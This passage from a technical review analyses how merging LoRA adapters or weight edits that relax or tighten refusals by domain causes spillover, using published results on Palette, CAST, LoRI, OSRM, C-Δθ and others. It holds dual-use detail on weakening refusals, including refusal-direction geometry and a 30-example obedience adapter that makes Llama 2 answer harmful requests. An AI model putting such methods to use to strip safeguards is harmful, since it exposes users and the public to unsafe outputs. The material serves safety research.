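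Palette did much better than CAST, the method that steers activations while the model runs, on the same pairs of domains:

| Model | Target domains, Palette | Target domains, CAST | Off-target, Palette | Off-target, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.8% | 25.6% | 83.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 16.8% | 82.1% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.4% | 29.9% | 90.3% | 62.4% |

CAST was worse on both counts, leaving more refusals in the domains the user was cleared for and removing more in the others. But this compares two whole methods, and it is weak evidence about merging because CAST has no adapters to merge. CAST's results for pairs of domains also don't fit its results for single domains. When Tan and colleagues used CAST to allow only violence in Llama 2, the model refused 4.8% of violence prompts and 2.1% of sexual prompts. When they allowed illegal activity as well, those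 rates rose to 46.9% and 58.9%. Allowing a second domain should not increase refusals, so the settings presumably changed between the two tests.

A more useful comparison would be a single Palette adapter trained to relax both domains at once. If it leaked as much as the merged pair, the leak would come from relaxing two domains rather than from adding two adapters. Tan and colleagues don't report this test.

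### What nobody has merged yet

Five domains allow 26 combinations of two or more, and the experiment tests five of those combinations. It includes no merge of three adapters, so it can't show whether the leak keeps growing at the rate seen in Llama 2 or levels off as it seems to in Qwen. For a provider with ten domains, most of the possible combinations include four or more domains.

Tan and colleagues trained separate adapters for chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, but report no merges of them. In the merges they do report, both adapters were trained on examples from every off-target domain, so spillover could be greater in a domain new to both. They acknowledge that closely related domains or conflicting preferences may need another way to resolve conflicts.

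Palette appears to be the only system with published tests of merged adapters that relax refusals in different domains. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) also merges refusal adapters, but they make a model refuse more, so that customers can't use features they haven't paid for. Merging these adapters with existing methods made the models refuse requests for features that should have stayed available. Spillover can therefore make a model refuse too much as well as comply too much.

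*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) combines adapters according to a user's access rights, as a provider of refusal adapters would. Its adapters hold knowledge about subjects such as art or history, and it averages their updates instead of adding them at full strength. The paper tests combinations of two and three domains with factual questions and does not measure refusals. On the main benchmark, merged versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered about 0.5% of questions correctly, whether two or three adapters were merged. With scores this close to zero, interference between adapters would be hard to detect.

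### Building one adapter for the whole combination

A provider can also avoid adding adapters together by generating a single adapter for the whole set of policies, as Pathmanathan and Huang do with the hypernetwork in Compliance2LoRA. To switch a policy off, the provider masks its description in the network's input, and the network generates different weights. Because the network processes the policies together before generating weights, it could in principle learn to correct for interactions that plain addition ignores.

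The method is useful only if it works for combinations that the network didn't see in training. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with policies on misinformation, privacy and sexual content. The training data included cases with one policy switched off but none with a pair of these switched off. They then switched off each pair and counted how many of the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes before answering, explicitly discussed each policy. A language model did the counting. As a comparison, they trained separate models for the same combinations. These are the changes for a reasoning model with seven billion parameters:

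| Policies switched off | Method | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | Generated adapter | −77% | −53% | +3% |
| | Separate model | −61% | −41% | −48% |
| Misinformation and sexual content | Generated adapter | −72% | +6% | −36% |
| | Separate model | −68% | +39% | −25% |
| Privacy and sexual content | Generated adapter | +35% | −54% | −32% |
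| | Separate model | −32% | −28% | −16% |

(The percentages come from the paper's raw counts. For one entry its summary table gives a different figure.)

The generated adapters reduced discussion of both masked policies in every case, so the network generalised to new pairs. They also changed how often the model discussed the third policy, which should have stayed the same. The change was small for two pairs, but with privacy and sexual content switched off, the number of traces that discussed misinformation rose from 266 to 359. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, discussion of the third policy changed by 11% to 20%, and for this pair, discussion of misinformation fell instead of rising.

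The separate models did worse. In the larger model, discussion of the third policy changed by 40% on average, compared with 15% for the generated adapters. Even training for the exact combination didn't keep the remaining policies in place here, so leaks in a merged model aren't necessarily caused by merging. Part of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs, because this comparison uses two separately trained models, whereas the generated adapters all come from one network.

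None of these numbers is a refusal rate. A model can refuse a request without discussing the policy, or discuss the policy and then comply. Pathmanathan and Huang found that switching off the policy on sexual content reduced discussion of it, but the answers stayed safe because the original model had already learned to refuse such requests. Switching off a policy also changes the model's behavior much less than a Palette adapter does. In a test after the first of two training stages, the larger model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of prompts in the category whose policy was off. A merged Palette model refuses perhaps one target prompt in eight. So the experiment can't show whether generated adapters would preserve other boundaries if they relaxed refusals as strongly as Palette does.

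*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for a related method, though again for adding refusals. The method places a few learned vectors, called control tokens, in front of the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each set of tokens makes the model refuse one category that may be unsuitable for some users, such as alcohol or betting. Sets trained separately can dominate one another when combined, so Peng and colleagues trained them in combinations. To limit the amount of training, they gave each combination size a fixed share of the training data, regardless of how many combinations of that size there were.

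With five tokens per category, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.8% of prompts in the active category when one was active and 100% when four were. Refusal of prompts outside the active categories fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In Palette's Llama models, by contrast, adding a second adapter increased spillover. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on larger combinations teaches the model a more precise boundary. The rate may also have fallen simply because there were only five categories. With four active, the model could wrongly refuse only prompts in the fifth category and general requests unrelated to any of the five.

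Training on combinations of adapters could plausibly prevent leaks that appear only after a merge, because the training can then penalise them. But the provider could no longer train each domain in isolation, which is part of what makes merging attractive. For Palette, it might be enough to merge two adapters and then train briefly on the off-target prompts that the merged model has stopped refusing. Tan and colleagues already select hard examples this way for single adapters, but they don't try it on merged ones.

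## Does making adapters orthogonal keep their boundaries apart?

Many merging methods keep adapters orthogonal, or at right angles, to limit any interference between them. This approach would suit a provider of refusal adapters, who could still train each one separately. But researchers use "orthogonal" for several properties, and most of them have little bearing on refusals in off-target domains.

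### Four meanings of orthogonality

Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. For two matrices, the inner product ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since an adapter's update is a product BA, we can also compare two adapters' A matrices or their B matrices. The rows of A are the input directions the adapter responds to, and the columns of B are the output directions in which it can shift the activations.

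| What is orthogonal | Condition |
|---|---|
| Whole updates | ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = 0 |
| Input directions | A₁A₂ᵀ = 0 |
| Output directions | B₁ᵀB₂ = 0 |
| Effects on behaviour | Each adapter changes refusals only in its own target domain |

A developer can check the three matrix conditions from the weights alone. If both adapters have rank 1, so that A is a single row a and B is a single column b, then

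⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = (b₁ · b₂)(a₁ · a₂)

Two whole updates are therefore orthogonal if either their input directions or their output directions are orthogonal. Orthogonal updates can still respond to the same prompts or shift activations in the same direction. The earlier toy adapters for chemistry and hate speech have a cosine similarity of only 0.006, yet both respond to the cybersecurity input.

Even adapters that meet all three matrix conditions can leak. Take a matrix that passes two inputs through unchanged, and let the refusal margin be the sum of the two outputs minus 0.5. The chemistry adapter cancels the first output and the hate-speech adapter cancels the second:

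```
ΔW₁  =  [ −1   0 ]        ΔW₂  =  [ 0    0 ]
        [  0   0 ]                [ 0   −1 ]
```

These are the margins for three prompts, where the model refuses if the margin is above zero:

| Prompt | Input | Original | Chemistry adapter | Hate-speech adapter | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hate speech | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
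| Cybersecurity | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Orthogonality prevents each adapter from interfering in the other's target domain. But the cybersecurity prompt activates the inputs of both adapters, and the merged model complies with it even though the model refuses with either adapter alone. Orthogonal shifts have a shorter sum than parallel ones, but this doesn't prevent compliance here because each adapter still lowers the margin by 1.

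### Adapters are nearly orthogonal anyway

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to orthogonal, so the cosine between separately trained adapters tends to be small without any special design. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.0066 across 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on documents, with every pair between 0.004 and 0.013.

Such a low figure doesn't show that the adapters learned different things. Training usually starts from a random A, which gives the adapter access to only r of the matrix's d input directions. Two adapters with different random starts therefore share few input directions, even if their training data are identical. *Mostly Reading* gives the expected cosine in that case as about r/d, which is 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs. By this reasoning, two chemistry adapters trained on the same examples could look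 almost orthogonal while removing the same refusals.

Differences between these tiny cosines can still be informative. The observed mean was nearly four times the r/d reference, which suggests that training moves the A matrices towards shared input directions. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from its own subject area, compared with 16% by chance.

Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, tested whether natural near-orthogonality is enough for merging. They trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, on questions about mathematics, medicine and finance. They then compared plain addition with a single adapter trained on the combined data. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

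| Adapters added | Cosine between updates (root mean square over layers) | Change in perplexity against joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.051 | −9.1% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.058 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | +27.6% |
| All three | not given | +49.7% |

The pairs with smaller cosines merged better, which supports orthogonality as a goal, though three pairs can't establish a trend. All three pairs were nearly orthogonal, but their results ranged from better than joint training to much worse, so a small cosine doesn't guarantee a good merge. The models were also poor in absolute terms, as the best pair on this comparison still had a perplexity of 439.

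*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found that plain addition did worse on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding four adapters together lowered the model's accuracy from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming problems. Two other methods, one of which adds the updates at half strength, kept the mathematics score close to the original. A provider of refusal adapters is less free to halve the updates, because that would also weaken the relaxation that cleared users need. Including a defective adapter in the merge increased the loss in mathematics from 10.5 points to 21.7.

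### Does enforcing orthogonality help?

Some methods encourage orthogonality during training. O-LoRA, which trains adapters one after another, penalises overlap between their input directions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a version that adds the squared entries of AᵢAₖᵀ to the training loss, where k is the new adapter and i is each earlier one.

*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) instead uses randomness to make adapters nearly orthogonal. It gives each adapter its own random A matrix, freezes it and trains only B. Independent random matrices have almost no overlap when their input dimension is much larger than their rank, so the whole updates are nearly orthogonal with high probability. Ordinary adapters' cosines stay small for the same reason, but freezing A also prevents training from pulling the A matrices together.

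They merged four adapters, for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety. Theirs is one of the few orthogonality experiments that measures refusal. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful requests and the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts, for each adapter alone and after the merge:

| Model | Adapter type | Refusal, alone | Refusal, merged | Programming, alone | Programming, merged |
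|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 91.6% | 84.4% | 50.8% | 22.3% |
| | LoRI | 92.8% | 86.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 91.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% | 44.1% |
| | LoRI | 94.7% | 83.8% | 45.1% | 45.5% |

In Llama, LoRI almost eliminated the loss in programming, which was 28.5 points with ordinary adapters, but it only reduced the loss in refusal from 7.2 points to 6.2. LoRI helped refusal more in Mistral, where the loss fell from 16.3 points to 10.9. Even there, merging ordinary adapters with DARE gave a refusal rate of 83.4%, almost the same as LoRI's.

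Part of the remaining loss may come from the safety adapter being too weak, rather than from the angles between adapters, because each adapter was merged at 0.4 of its full strength. Testing the safety adapter alone at 0.4 would show how much of the loss comes from this scaling. Zhang, You and colleagues consider merging insufficient where safety guarantees must be strong, and recommend training on safety first and then adapting the resulting model to each task.

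A frozen random A is also a drawback for a provider who wants to relax refusals selectively, because it passes on part of almost any activation, whatever the prompt's domain. B alone then has to learn which prompts to leave unchanged. The proof of near-orthogonality doesn't involve the training data.

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* offers more direct evidence that orthogonality helps, although it tests task accuracy, not refusal. Its method needs no data and adjusts finished adapters so that their A matrices overlap less with one another. It does the same separately for their B matrices, and penalises large changes to either. On eight image-classification tasks, this step alone raised the merged accuracy of three vision models from 74.1% to 76.9%, from 75.9% to 78.1% and from 79.8% to 83.0%. The accuracy of the individual adapters barely changed. Reversing the optimisation to make the adapters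 less orthogonal sharply reduced merged accuracy, but it may also have damaged the individual adapters.

The full method also merges the sizes and directions of the updates separately. On six language tasks with Llama 3 8B, it raised average accuracy from 83.6% to 87.1%, still about five points below the separate adapters' 92.5%.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) enforced a stricter condition in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* and found no such benefit. Each of their adapters taught an image generator one concept, such as a particular object. For each merge, they randomly assigned every output coordinate to at most one adapter and set the other adapter's contribution there to zero. The two shifts then have an inner product of exactly zero on every input.

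Deleting outputs could affect the images, so the researchers included a control that deleted the same share of each adapter's outputs but let the remaining ones overlap. They generated 1,740 images per method, four for each possible pair of 30 concepts, and asked five people which image better represented both concepts. The orthogonal version won 52.7% of comparisons with the control, close to an even split. Plain addition beat the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time, mainly because its images looked better. They conclude that orthogonality by itself did not separate the concepts, and that some interaction between adapters may be useful.

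Generating an image that shows two concepts at once is a different task from getting a model to relax its boundaries in two domains and keep the rest. Still, the method meets the condition on output directions as fully as possible, and the adapters' effects didn't become more distinct. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues take a similar view of language adapters, attributing interference mainly to nonlinear representations that the adapters share. In their tests, small changes in the angles between updates didn't improve answers, but the merged models answered almost no questions correctly, so the result is weak evidence.

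### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Another idea is to find the part of the weights that controls safety and keep other updates out of it. Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether such a part exists, but they compare different things.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, 2025) trained adapters to make models refuse more often. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell from 40.1% to 7.8%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 71.2% to 70.2%. Training all the weights on the same data cut the jailbreak success rate to 0.05% but lowered mathematics accuracy to 60.4%.

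To explain the difference, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The highest cosine was typically below 0.1 for the adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapters' near-orthogonality is to the original model, not to each other, and it arose without being imposed.

The low figure is also close to chance. Eight directions on each side give 64 cosines per matrix, and a model of this size has around 200 matrices. If the directions were random in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine would be about 0.06. Since A starts out random, the adapters may not have moved far from where they began. The comparison between subjects is more informative. Adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original model than the safety adapter did, and they damaged the model's general abilities more.

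*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared weight updates with each other. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights from its safety-trained version's and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture of the two.

Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved its effect better than keeping a random part of equal size. This was true both of updates that improved mathematics and of updates that increased harm, whereas a subspace specific to safety should matter more for the harmful ones. Any change within the subspace seems to have a large effect.

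The mixture, which contained 20% harmful examples, tested whether a developer could filter out the harm. Training on it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics score from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace lowered both. It reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness by about the same amount.

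Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for other shared safety directions and found that updates from harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematical ones. If safety had its own subspace, harmful updates should overlap with those from safety training, because both change the same behaviour, in opposite ways. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematical prompts.

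These measurements cover only the strongest directions, so they don't rule out a narrower mechanism. A refusal direction can control behaviour without accounting for much of the variation in activations, and Arditi and colleagues found directions that control refusal in 13 models. But the results are evidence against the simple approach of computing a safety subspace from the weights and removing it from every adapter. Separating refusals about chemistry from refusals about biology is unlikely to be easier than separating harmful answers from mathematics.

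### Orthogonal directions that control the same refusals

The most relevant evidence on refusal comes from studies of activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of comparing average activations. They trained each direction so that removing it makes the model answer harmful requests but leaves its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

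They then trained several orthogonal directions together and required every combination with non-negative weights to control refusal too. The set of these combinations is called a cone. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1). They found cones with several dimensions, so a model can have multiple orthogonal directions that all control refusal. If two adapters each acted on a different one, their outputs could be orthogonal and both could still weaken refusal in general. The same happens in the two-input example, where the margin depends on both outputs.

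Wollschläger and colleagues also show that intervening on one direction can affect another that is orthogonal to it. Suppose a prompt's activations along two orthogonal directions are (1, 1), and the next layer adds half of the first activation to the second, making the second 1.5. If a researcher removes the first direction, the next layer has nothing to add, so the second activation stays at 1, a third lower than it would have been. Park and colleagues saw a similar effect with harm signals, where a component orthogonal to general harm often strengthened general harm in later layers.

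For this reason, Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if intervening on one doesn't change the model's representation of the other in any later layer, even through nonlinear effects. They found several refusal directions that meet this criterion, so refusal seems to involve more than one mechanism.

Independent mechanisms would make interactions between adapters less likely, but they don't necessarily correspond to different domains. The researchers trained their directions on a broad mixture of harmful prompts. If two independent mechanisms each contribute to refusals about chemistry, hate speech and malware, an adapter that weakens either one will weaken refusals in all three domains.

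### Orthogonal to the prompts instead

A short formula separates what orthogonality between adapters can achieve from what it can't. Let s₁ = ΔW₁h and s₂ = ΔW₂h be the shifts that two adapters cause in one matrix's output on a prompt with activations h. If the shifts are small, the merged change in the refusal margin is approximately

(change from adapter 1 alone) + (change from adapter 2 alone) + s₁ᵀCs₂

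where the matrix C describes how the margin curves as the output changes. Only the last term, the interaction, depends on how the two shifts relate to each other. It disappears if the shifts are orthogonal and the margin curves equally in every direction, but with uneven curvature it can remain. The changes from the single adapters are the same at any angle. Orthogonality between adapters can therefore reduce interactions at best, and it can't stop separate leaks from accumulating.

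To prevent the leaks themselves, a developer has to make s₁ and s₂ small on off-target prompts, which depends on the adapters and the prompts together. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, take this approach for ordinary tasks. On an input h₁ from task 1, the adapter for task 2 adds an unwanted shift of B₂A₂h₁, which vanishes if A₂h₁ = 0. They therefore choose A₂ to respond as little as possible to activations from task 1. They collect such activations in the rows of a matrix H₁ and solve

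minimise ‖A₂H₁ᵀ‖² subject to A₂A₂ᵀ = I

The constraint rules out the trivial answer A₂ = 0. The solution is the r directions where task 1's activations are weakest. The minimum is usually above zero because real activations extend somewhat in every direction.

In the earlier toy case, a cybersecurity prompt is (1, 0) and a chemistry prompt is (1, 1). If H₁ holds cybersecurity prompts, the method, called OSRM, would choose the selective solution for the chemistry adapter, a single row (0, 1) that gives 0 on cybersecurity and 1 on chemistry. A penalty on overlap with the hate-speech adapter would not specifically favour that row.

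Zhang and Zhou tested OSRM on eight English language-understanding tasks. With plain scaled addition, OSRM raised the average score of merged Llama 3 8B adapters from 63.3% to 72.8%. More than half of that gain came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 10.0% to 52.9%. With TIES merging, OSRM did not improve the average (53.0% without it and 52.7% with it). The separate adapters averaged 88.8%, 16 points higher than the better merge.

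The protection is also weaker in practice than in the formula. Keeping A₂ fixed at its computed value hurt accuracy on the adapter's own task, so Zhang and Zhou use that value only as a starting point for training. They report that A then changes by up to about 14%. Collecting more activations didn't reliably improve results. Several merging methods worked better with 10 or 100 samples per task than with 5,000, possibly because avoiding too many of another task's activations also discards features that both tasks need. Refusal domains share many features, so this tradeoff could be severe for chemistry and biology.

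Theoretical work also suggests that overlap in the data matters. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) proves that a merged model's classification margins stay close to their ideal values if the tasks' data, rather than their adapters, are nearly orthogonal. The guarantee weakens as the overlap between the data grows. Making two adapters orthogonal doesn't reduce this overlap, such as the similarities between requests about explosives and requests about poisons.

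OSRM as published protects only the tasks in the merge. To protect refusals, a developer would have to build H₁ from activations in off-target domains, and any domain missing from that sample would be unprotected. These activations also come from the original model, so they may no longer match the merged model's once other adapters have changed earlier layers. Palette trains on off-target prompts for the same purpose, penalising the shift itself instead of restricting A in advance, but its merged adapters still leaked.

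None of these orthogonality studies merges adapters that relax refusals in different domains. A direct test could use Palette's merged pairs, whose leaks varied widely. In the Llama models, the disinformation and sexual-content pair fell furthest below the additive prediction. If orthogonality between adapters matters for refusal, these two adapters should overlap more than the other pairs do. If they don't, it would be more useful to examine their shifts on the leaked prompts.

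## What happens when adapters that strengthen refusal are merged?

Providers sometimes also need to tighten refusals, for example to stop a customer-service model from giving legal advice. Merging adapters trained for this could make the model refuse requests it should answer, as happened with LOCKET's adapters. In the most detailed test, each update raised refusal far outside its own category, but averaging the updates reduced over-refusal.

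### Five edits for five categories

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, strengthened refusal of requests involving crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content in six Llama and Gemma models. They used masked weight edits rather than LoRA adapters. A LoRA update can change every entry of a weight matrix but has a low rank, while a masked edit changes only selected entries. Either kind can be added or averaged.

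To select the entries, they ran each prompt twice, once followed by a refusing phrase and once by a complying phrase. They estimated how much each output channel of the model's feed-forward layers contributed to the difference between the two runs. For each category they kept the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold under 5% of the model's weights. They then trained two copies of the model on the category's prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the selected weights. The edit is the difference between the two copies' weights, multiplied by a strength factor.

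In Llama 3.1 8B, the crime edit raised refusal on 500 crime prompts from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusal on 500 harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Editing the same matrices without the mask raised refusal to 86.0% on the crime prompts and 15.4% on the harmless ones. The health and legal edits were weaker, and the model refused 51.4% of health prompts and 42.6% of legal prompts. Those prompts ask for medical or legal advice, and the original model answered most of them.

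### One edit raises refusal everywhere

Kasliwal and colleagues also tested each edited model on SORRY-Bench, which covers many categories of harm. These are the refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B (the hate, legal and sexual sets include some additional categories):

| Edit | Crime prompts | Hate prompts | Health prompts | Legal prompts | Sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.3% | 76.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
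| Crime | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Hate | 95.6% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Health | 96.7% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Legal | 98.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Sexual | 98.9% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 100% | 97.5% |

The crime edit raised refusal on the health set from 50% to 90%. That set has only about ten prompts, so the change is four more refusals, but the larger sets show the same pattern. No edit raised refusal the most in its own category. The hate edit raised refusal of hate prompts by 10 points, while each of the other four raised it by about 19 or 20. In Gemma 3 4B, the crime edit raised refusal on the legal set from 30% to 95%, while the legal edit raised it to only 75%.

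The edits thus separate harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than they separate one type of harm from another. Kasliwal and colleagues treat the wider refusals as a benefit, and for a general-purpose assistant they may be. They would be a problem for a publisher of adult fiction that wanted only to stop legal advice, since the legal edit raised refusal on the sexual set from 67.5% to 97.5%.

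The masks for different categories overlap heavily. The Jaccard index divides the number of channels that two masks share by the number that appear in at least one of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averages 0.571 over the ten pairs of categories, a value at which two masks share about 73% of their channels. Two random masks that each cover 20% of channels would share about 20% of theirs, for an index of about 0.11.

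Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that one sparse network handles much of refusal across categories, but their selection method favours this result. It compares refusing with complying on the same prompt and uses the same phrases for every category, so it mainly finds channels involved in refusing and could miss channels that detect a particular harm.

The location of an edit also explains only part of its effect. In a control experiment, training edits on the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked ones lowered refusal in the target categories by 20 points on average in Llama 3.1 8B, but by less than 4 in Gemma 3 4B. If almost any set of channels can produce the refusals, keeping two edits in separate channels wouldn't necessarily keep their effects in separate domains.

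### Merging the edits

The merging rule looks selective but is a plain average. Where two masks overlap, it averages the two edits, and where only one edit changes a channel, it halves that edit. Both cases give (edit 1 + edit 2) / 2. These are the refusal rates after merging, with the rates for single edits in brackets:

| Model and merged categories | Crime | Hate | Health | Sexual | Harmless prompts |
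|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B: sexual, health | | | 39.6% (53.0%) | 82.2% (88.2%) | 1.6% (6.0–6.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate | 80.6% (81.2%) | 82.0% (88.2%) | | | 0.8% (1.4–2.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B: sexual, health | | | 28.6% (35.8%) | 32.6% (51.8%) | 3.0% (2.4–3.0%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate, sexual | 80.0% (81.2%) | 82.2% (88.2%) | | 43.4% (51.8%) | 1.2% (1.4–2.6%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B: crime, hate, health | 79.8% (81.2%) | 80.2% (88.2%) | 31.6% (35.8%) | | 1.2% (1.4–3.0%) |

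In Gemma, merging cut over-refusal by about three quarters while the model kept most of the added refusals. In Llama, only refusal of crime prompts stayed within about two points after merging, although Kasliwal and colleagues say that every category did. Refusal of hate prompts fell by 6 to 8 points, and refusal of sexual prompts fell by 19 points when the other edit was for health.

The main limitation is the blank cells: the paper gives refusal rates only for the categories in each merge, so it doesn't measure spillover from a merged model into other harmful categories. Its statement that merging works "without cross-category interference" is therefore untested. All results come from a single training run. Llama models with a single edit also refuse more target prompts and fewer harmless ones here than in the paper's main results, and a change in strength alone is unlikely to explain this.

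Halving the edits may have weakened refusal so little because the edits share components. Suppose every edit raises the refusal margin by 3 on any harmful prompt and by another 1 in its own category. Alone, the sexual edit adds 4 to the margin on sexual prompts. When it is averaged with the health edit, the sexual edit contributes 2 and the health edit 1.5, for a total of 3.5. If a harmless prompt resembles sexual content and only the sexual edit raises its margin, by 2, the average raises it by only 1. Averaging therefore preserves the effects that the edits share and shrinks those specific to one edit, including many of its errors.

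The Llama results fit this account. Refusal of sexual prompts was higher in the merge with crime and hate (43.4%) than in the merge with health (32.6%), although a three-way average would apply the sexual edit at only a third of its strength. The crime and hate edits probably also raised refusal of sexual prompts. But the same account predicts that averaging won't remove spillover. In the example, the merged model's margin also rises by 3 on crime prompts, which neither edit targets, just as it would with either edit alone.

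### Diluted safety

Dilution was the first safety problem that researchers found in merged models. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, combined general chat models with specialists that had weaker safety training. Merging Llama 3 8B (alignment score 97.9) with a biology specialist (48.3) using TIES gave a score of 89.3. Merging Mistral 7B (91.5) with a science specialist (64.8) gave 72.7. When the researchers chose the merging weights using only specialist questions, the merged scores fell to 79.8 and 61.6. Adding examples of refusals to that data raised the scores to 96.0 and 78.1, with little effect on specialist accuracy.

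Averaging a chat model with the pretrained model it was trained from can also weaken its refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowered the chat model's safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, towards the pretrained model's level. Scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed, so averaging weakened the model's safe behaviour without giving it new dangerous knowledge.

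A developer can also use dilution deliberately, by averaging a risky adapter with a safe one. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, merged two adapters for Llama 2 7B. One came from 30 examples of unconditional obedience and made the model answer many harmful requests. The other came from a similarly small set of refusals. As the safety adapter's weight λ rose, the obedience adapter's weight fell to 1 − λ:

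| Weight of the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the highest harm rating | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

The first step of 0.1 changed almost nothing, while the last removed 31 points. This would happen if the adapters shifted the margin steadily and most prompts crossed the threshold near the end. A developer who tested only weights up to 0.3 would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of 0.4. At 0.4 the model also refused more harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

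Because both weights changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from adding the safety adapter and how much from weakening the obedience adapter. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) describes a suitable control, which mixes the adapter with a random one of the same size. The random adapter dilutes it equally but hasn't been trained. The same control would show whether the fall in over-refusal after merging C-Δθ edits comes from anything more than halving them.

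Dilution can also protect a model's abilities. In *Audit Before You Merge*, halving the strength of the four merged adapters recovered nearly two thirds of the programming accuracy that the model lost at full strength.

### When the larger update wins

Averaging weakens every update by the same factor, but it doesn't make them equally influential. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B for two safety tasks. One model learned to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and the other learned to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the models with equal weights:

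| Model | Harm levels classified correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classifier | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged, plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged, TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged, DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

(A fourth method, spherical interpolation, gave almost the same results as the plain average.)

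The merged models kept most of the refusal behavior but lost most of the classification ability. The refusal update was four to five times as large as the classification update in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues had trained the refusal adapter on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. Opposed directions can't explain the result, because the two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.011.

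TIES increases the larger update's advantage when two updates change a weight in opposite directions. Suppose the refusal update changes a weight by −0.4 and the classification update changes it by +0.1. A plain average gives −0.15, which reflects both updates. TIES chooses the negative sign, discards the +0.1 and keeps −0.4. Across the model, TIES chose the refusal update's sign in 73.5% of these conflicts. In a merge of refusal adapters, it could therefore keep nearly all of the larger update's spillover while removing even the intended effect of the smaller one.

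Size is only part of the explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal adapter on 9,000 examples, no merging method preserved both classification and refusal. The plain average still classified only 10.5% of prompts correctly, and its refusal rate on jailbreaks fell to 58.8%. DARE with TIES now classified more prompts correctly (20.0%) but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, about as many as the original model.

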